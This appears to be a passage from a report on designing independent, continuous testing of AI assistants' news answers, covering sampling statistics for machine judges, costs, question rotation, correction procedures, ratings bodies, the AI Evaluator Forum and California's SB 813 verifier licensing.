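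Open data cannot reveal a test that the tester ran but did not publish. Suppose a tester compares two equally good assistants on ten subjects, and counts a gap as real if chance would produce one that large only 5 per cent of the time. The tester has about a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one false winner, because 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. If it publishes only that subject, readers will see nothing wrong, even if they can check every answer on it. The tester can prevent this by publishing its subjects, pass mark and comparisons in advance, then reporting all the results. It can keep the questions secret until the test is over.

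Openness also has a drawback, since published questions can end up in training data. Epoch therefore had a sound reason to keep FrontierMath's problems private. But because readers could not check the problems themselves, they had to rely on Epoch, and they needed to know who owned the problems and who had seen the solutions.

Findings from a tester with a stake in the result deserve consideration if it publishes its questions, answers and marking, because sceptics can then repeat the work. If the tester keeps this material secret, it should first answer the six questions in public and let an outsider with no stake in the result inspect the material.

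## How could these institutions test AI continuously?

A one-off study of AI assistants is out of date within months. Fathom, which campaigns for licensed private testers of AI, points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. The public broadcasters are looking for ways to repeat their 2025 study of news answers on a rolling basis, but the EBU accepts that its method relies too heavily on journalists for a large, regular test.

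### The cost of marking every answer

In 2025 the journalists marked 3,062 answers, including those to local questions. If each took 30 minutes, a round would need

3,062 × 0.5 ≈ 1,530 hours,

and four rounds a year would need about 6,100 hours, nearly four people's full-time work. Half an hour is an assumption and may be too low, since some answers took several hours to check. An average of one hour would double the total.

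If 22 broadcasters shared the 6,100 hours a year equally, each would spend about 280 hours, or €14,000 if an hour of a journalist's time costs €50. Most national broadcasters could afford that. It would be harder to take 271 journalists away from their other work every three months and still publish before the assistants change again.

Asking the questions and saving the answers adds about 150 hours a round, at three minutes per answer. A program could do this faster where the developers' terms allow it.

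### Letting a machine mark and people check

A language model can mark every answer in a few hours, but it will make mistakes. If people also mark a random sample, they can measure those mistakes and correct the total.

Suppose the assistants give 3,000 answers in a round, and a machine judge finds a significant problem in 1,140 of them, or 38 per cent. Journalists then mark 400 randomly chosen answers without seeing the machine's marks.

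| Sample of 400 answers | Journalist finds a problem | Journalist finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Machine finds a problem | 130 | 20 |
| Machine finds none | 50 | 200 |

The machine missed 50 problems and raised 20 false alarms, so it undercounted by 30 in 400, or 7.5 percentage points. Adding this to its result for all 3,000 answers gives a corrected rate of

38 + 7.5 = 45.5 per cent.

The correction has a margin of error because it comes from a sample. The journalists and the machine disagreed on 70 of the 400 answers, so the margin is

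1.96 × √((70/400 − 0.075²) ÷ 400) ≈ 0.04,

or 4 points either way.

Most of the saving comes from marking only a sample of the answers by hand. The 400 human marks alone would give an estimate of 45 per cent, with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Adding this rather poor machine judge improves precision about as much as marking another 185 answers by hand. A judge that disagreed with the journalists on only 20 answers would cut the margin to about 2 points.

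Marking 400 answers takes 200 hours. Having a second journalist also mark 100 of them would add 50 hours and provide a measure of rater agreement, which the 2025 study lacked. The total would be 250 hours a round, or 1,000 hours a year for four rounds, about a sixth of the original figure.

The broadcasters could use some of the time they save to write 300 questions instead of 30, which would roughly halve the 2025 study's likely margin of 4.4 points. Combining this with the 4 points from sampling would give a total margin of √(2.2² + 4²), or about 4.6 points, so the less time-consuming design would be almost as precise as the original.

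It would still miss small changes. The margin of error on the difference between two such rounds is about 6.5 points, so a fall from 45 to 38 per cent would be detectable, but a fall to 42 might be chance.

### When machine judges mislead

A language model used as a judge can make the same errors it is meant to find if it relies on old training data. In the EBU study, journalists at Deutsche Welle found answers that still named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken office. A judge with the same outdated information would mark those answers correct. Testers can reduce this risk by giving the judge a dated fact sheet for each question.

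A correction that is right for the total can still be wrong for individual assistants. Suppose the judge undercounts Gemini's problems by 15 points and the other three assistants' by 5. Adding the average of 7.5 points to every assistant's problem rate would make Gemini look better than it is and the others worse. Each assistant therefore needs its own correction, but with 100 human marks per assistant, each correction would have a margin of error of about 8 points. Combining four quarterly rounds would halve that margin, so the broadcasters could publish the overall rate every quarter and a ranking once a year.

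A random sample can also miss rare dangers. If one answer in 500 contains seriously harmful advice, a random sample of 400 has only a 55 per cent chance of including one. People should therefore also read every answer that the judge flags as dangerous, but leave these extra answers out of the correction, since they are not a random sample.

Some criteria are easier to automate than others. Simple software can count missing links and compare quotes with the original. A language model given the cited article can check whether the article supports a claim. ChatGPT, for example, claimed that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungary, but the article it cited, by Switzerland's SRF, reported that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. Judging context is harder to automate. Sweden's SVT complained that one Gemini answer about Viktor Orbán mixed facts, opinions and analysis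 into a "mishmash" that an average reader could hardly untangle. Journalists should spend most of their time on answers like that.

Testers will also need to replace the judge as better models come out. Before switching, they should have the new judge mark some saved answers from earlier rounds. Otherwise, a stricter judge could make the assistants appear to have got worse.

### Choosing the questions

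Developers can prepare for a test they know. CJR describes a study of Chatbot Arena, a popular public ranking of models, which found that OpenAI, Meta and Google had privately tested many versions of their models and released only the best scores. This can raise a company's published score by luck alone. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance typically shifts scores by 2 points, the best will score nearly 4 points above its true level. A rolling test should therefore cover only products that the public can use, with mostly new questions each time.

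If every question in each round is new, a change in the error rate may only mean that the questions became harder or easier, so a round of 300 questions could include 60 that never change. For news, where the right answers change, the testers could keep the form of a question, such as how many people died in the most recent major earthquake, and update the answer each quarter.

These core questions can't stay completely secret, because typing one into ChatGPT sends it to OpenAI. Testers could check whether this affects the results by comparing the core questions with the new ones. If the failure rate on core questions fell from 40 to 20 per cent while the rate on new ones stayed at 40, the testers should suspect that the developer had learned the core questions, and replace them.

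Asking an assistant the same question repeatedly shows how consistent it is, but five answers to one question take as long to mark as answers to five different questions. Repeating about 30 questions five times each would be enough. Testers could also ask each assistant 20 questions every week and have software mark the answers, to detect sudden changes between the main rounds.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers record their plan in advance, explain any later changes, and keep the planned results separate from exploratory findings.

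### Replies and corrections

The broadcasters saved the text of each answer, the addresses of its sources and the position of each link. A continuing test should also save copies of the cited pages, because publishers edit and delete pages. Without a copy, testers may be unable to settle a dispute six months later about whether a source supported a claim.

Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the company a set period to respond to the findings, either by fixing a fault or by disputing it with reasons. The tester then retests the product and checks that the repair hasn't broken anything else. A separate panel of experts hears technical disputes, and unresolved ones stay visible in the record. For a test of everyday answers, the panel could be two journalists from other newsrooms.

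A right of reply can bias the results if testers review only the marks that companies dispute. In the worked example, the journalists failed 180 of the 400 answers. If companies got 12 of those marks overturned, the corrected rate would fall from 45.5 to 42.5 per cent. But no company will complain about an answer that a journalist wrongly passed, so the panel should also re-mark a random sample of the passes.

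Testers should list every correction in a public log, with the old score, the new score and the reason, so that people who reuse a score can find out that it has changed.

### Shared news benchmarks

In the summer of 2025, a Northwestern University project called Generative AI in the Newsroom brought together 23 journalists to imagine a benchmark for AI in news. CJR reports that they identified six uses of AI for it to test: extracting information, searching by meaning, summarising, converting material to another format, background research and fact-checking. Newsrooms would contribute tasks and share the cost of testing. The workshop had not produced a working benchmark when CJR wrote about it.

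These are mostly tasks that journalists would give to AI, whereas the broadcasters' study tested the answers that the public gets. A tool that summarises a reporter's notes well may still name the wrong person when a reader asks who the Pope is. One organisation could run both tests, but it should report the scores separately.

The main objection is that newsrooms differ too much for one benchmark to be useful to all of them. CJR's writers found GPT-5 slightly better at identifying when, where and by whom a photo was taken. Although both tasks depend on visual reasoning, the investigative group Bellingcat found it much worse than an earlier OpenAI model at working out where a photo was taken. Confidentiality is another obstacle, because the most realistic material for testing document search includes unpublished files that a newsroom cannot share.

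These objections matter less for a benchmark of the answers AI gives the public, because broadcasters already have a common set of questions and the material is public.

### A Euro NCAP for AI

A ratings body for AI would work like Euro NCAP does for cars, testing every major assistant in the same way, awarding stars and tightening the criteria as products improved. Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute has a similar aim, but it focuses on young people and takes money from AI companies. Consumer groups could run a broader scheme through ICRT, their existing testing consortium, and exclude developers from membership.

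The biggest difficulty is how quickly AI models change. An AI developer may replace its model several times in the three years between Euro NCAP updates. A rating would have to name the model and the test date, and expire when the model changes or after three months, whichever comes first.

Companies might also design their products just to do well on the test. After decades of testing, Euro NCAP has had to add more driving on real roads to stop carmakers from developing safety technology just to meet its criteria, as Smy reports in *Euro NCAP to stop automakers ‘gaming’ crash tests with real-world testing*. AI developers could tailor their products to a test more easily, since they can adjust a product after it has gone on sale.

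Separate ratings for news, health, money and children's use would be more useful than a single overall rating, and a different institution could be responsible for each.

### Common standards from the AI Evaluator Forum

Common standards would leave each tester in charge of its own work but set minimum conditions for calling a test independent. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that say they work in the public interest. *AI Evaluator Forum*, the notice of the forum's public launch from the non-profit AI research laboratory Transluce, lists speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and Transluce, among others, but none from a broadcaster, library or consumer group.

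*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the requirements of the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, which dates from 2025. The evaluator should at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally to examine its internals. The evaluator also needs enough computing power and time, and control over the scope, the methods and the presentation of results.

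The broadcasters' study would probably meet most of these conditions, since the journalists could ask whatever they liked and nobody outside could block publication. A consumer group could attach a short statement to each test listing the conditions the test had met. Writing this would take a few hours and help readers compare tests.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. The standard can reveal that a developer gave a tester too little time, but it can't make the developer give more. It was also written for tests of the most advanced models, and is less useful on questions that matter in consumer tests, such as whether the tester used an ordinary account.

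### Licensed private verifiers

Under a licensing scheme, a government approves private organisations to check AI systems. California passed the first law of this kind in the United States in September 2026. *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for "independent verification organizations", which developers do not have to hire. A verifier may accept payment from the company it assesses, but the amount cannot depend on the result.

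Fathom sponsored the law. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). TechNet warned that companies would face different and possibly incompatible standards in each state. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' association, among the opponents of an earlier version.

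CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators removed a legal protection for developers of certified AI products from the bill. Under the original bill, if a certified product injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could prove otherwise. Under the amended bill, a court may consider an audit but need not treat it as decisive.

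Other states have taken different approaches. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five verifiers, and that Illinois will require the largest developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law.

Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these schemes focus on the largest developers and catastrophic risks, and so neglect more common harms. All four authors belong to an evaluation foundation and so have an interest in a wider market for evaluators, but the laws support their objection. The Illinois audits concern catastrophic risks, and California's law defines an audit as a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Neither kind of audit would measure how often a chatbot gives renters bad advice.

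Universities and non-profit groups can apply to become verifiers in California, so a university laboratory might use a licence to win audit work. A consumer group has less reason to apply, because the law defines an auditor as someone who works on behalf of a third party, which seems to exclude an organisation that tests products for its own readers. Such testers do not need a licence, and future laws should not require them to have one.

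### Coordinated flaw reporting

A tester who finds a fault in one product often has no easy way to warn other companies whose products may share it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by 34 experts, proposes a central system that would pass reports to every affected developer, along with a safe harbour for the people who send them. Nadine Farid Johnson, policy director of the Knight Institute at Columbia University, supports the plan and notes that it also calls for governments to favour externally evaluated AI systems when deciding what to buy.

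For example, when librarians complained to Clarivate about blocked searches for "Tulsa race massacre", a central system could have sent their report to Microsoft, which supplied the filter, with a request to check whether the same settings were blocking history searches elsewhere.

HackerOne's safe harbour covers part of the legal protection, but the shared reporting system still appears to be a proposal.

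The main weakness of reports as a form of continuous testing is that they do not give an error rate. A thousand complaints about ChatGPT and a hundred about Copilot may only mean that ChatGPT has more users. Reports are better as a source of test questions. If libraries reported several failed searches about one subject, a university could write 50 similar searches and measure how often each product fails on them.

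### What each proposal might cost

Only California has published a cost estimate. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) put the cost of a state register of AI auditors at $5 million to $10 million a year. CIO Dive reported that a revised version of the bill became law alongside the licensing scheme, so the final cost may differ. The other figures below are rough calculations that assume labour costs €50 an hour.

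| Proposal | Cost a year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly benchmark of news answers | About €130,000 | 1,000 hours of marking, 960 of writing questions and 600 of putting them to assistants |
| Euro NCAP for AI | €2 million or more | A staff of 20 at €100,000 each |
| AI Evaluator Forum standard | A few hours per test | A statement of the conditions the test met |
| Licensed verifiers | $5 million to $10 million in California | The register of auditors; companies pay for the audits |
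| Coordinated flaw reporting | About €250,000 | Sorting 10,000 reports at half an hour each |

Developers could pay for some of this without choosing the testers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading companies pool money in a common assessment fund. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, find the founding members and provide the first money. Testers would then depend less on any one company, but the industry as a whole could still decide how much testing to fund.

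The broadcasters do not need such a fund. If 22 of them split the cost of the quarterly benchmark, each would pay less than €6,000, plus a share of a statistician's salary. They could also start without a new law or any developer's permission.

### How the four institutions could share the work

Broadcasters would write the news questions and mark the sample in their own languages. A university would draw the sample, test the machine judges and calculate the margins of error. It could also repeat the analysis whenever a company disputed the result.

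Libraries could keep the saved answers, cited pages and correction log for decades, as they do with newspapers. They could also release old questions once testers no longer need to keep them secret. Consumer groups would add questions about money, health and refunds, and use their experience with ratings to present the results to people choosing an assistant.

Small institutions could easily end up supplying material for a test that others control. In a joint exercise by government institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models. In the 12 African evaluation projects they also examined, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing, funding or access it needed never achieved more than partial independence.

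Georgia's GPB or Lithuania's LRT could be in a similar position if a large broadcaster or university ran the programme for everyone. To avoid this, each member should be able to put the questions to the assistants itself, keep its own copy of the answers, and publish its results even if the others object.
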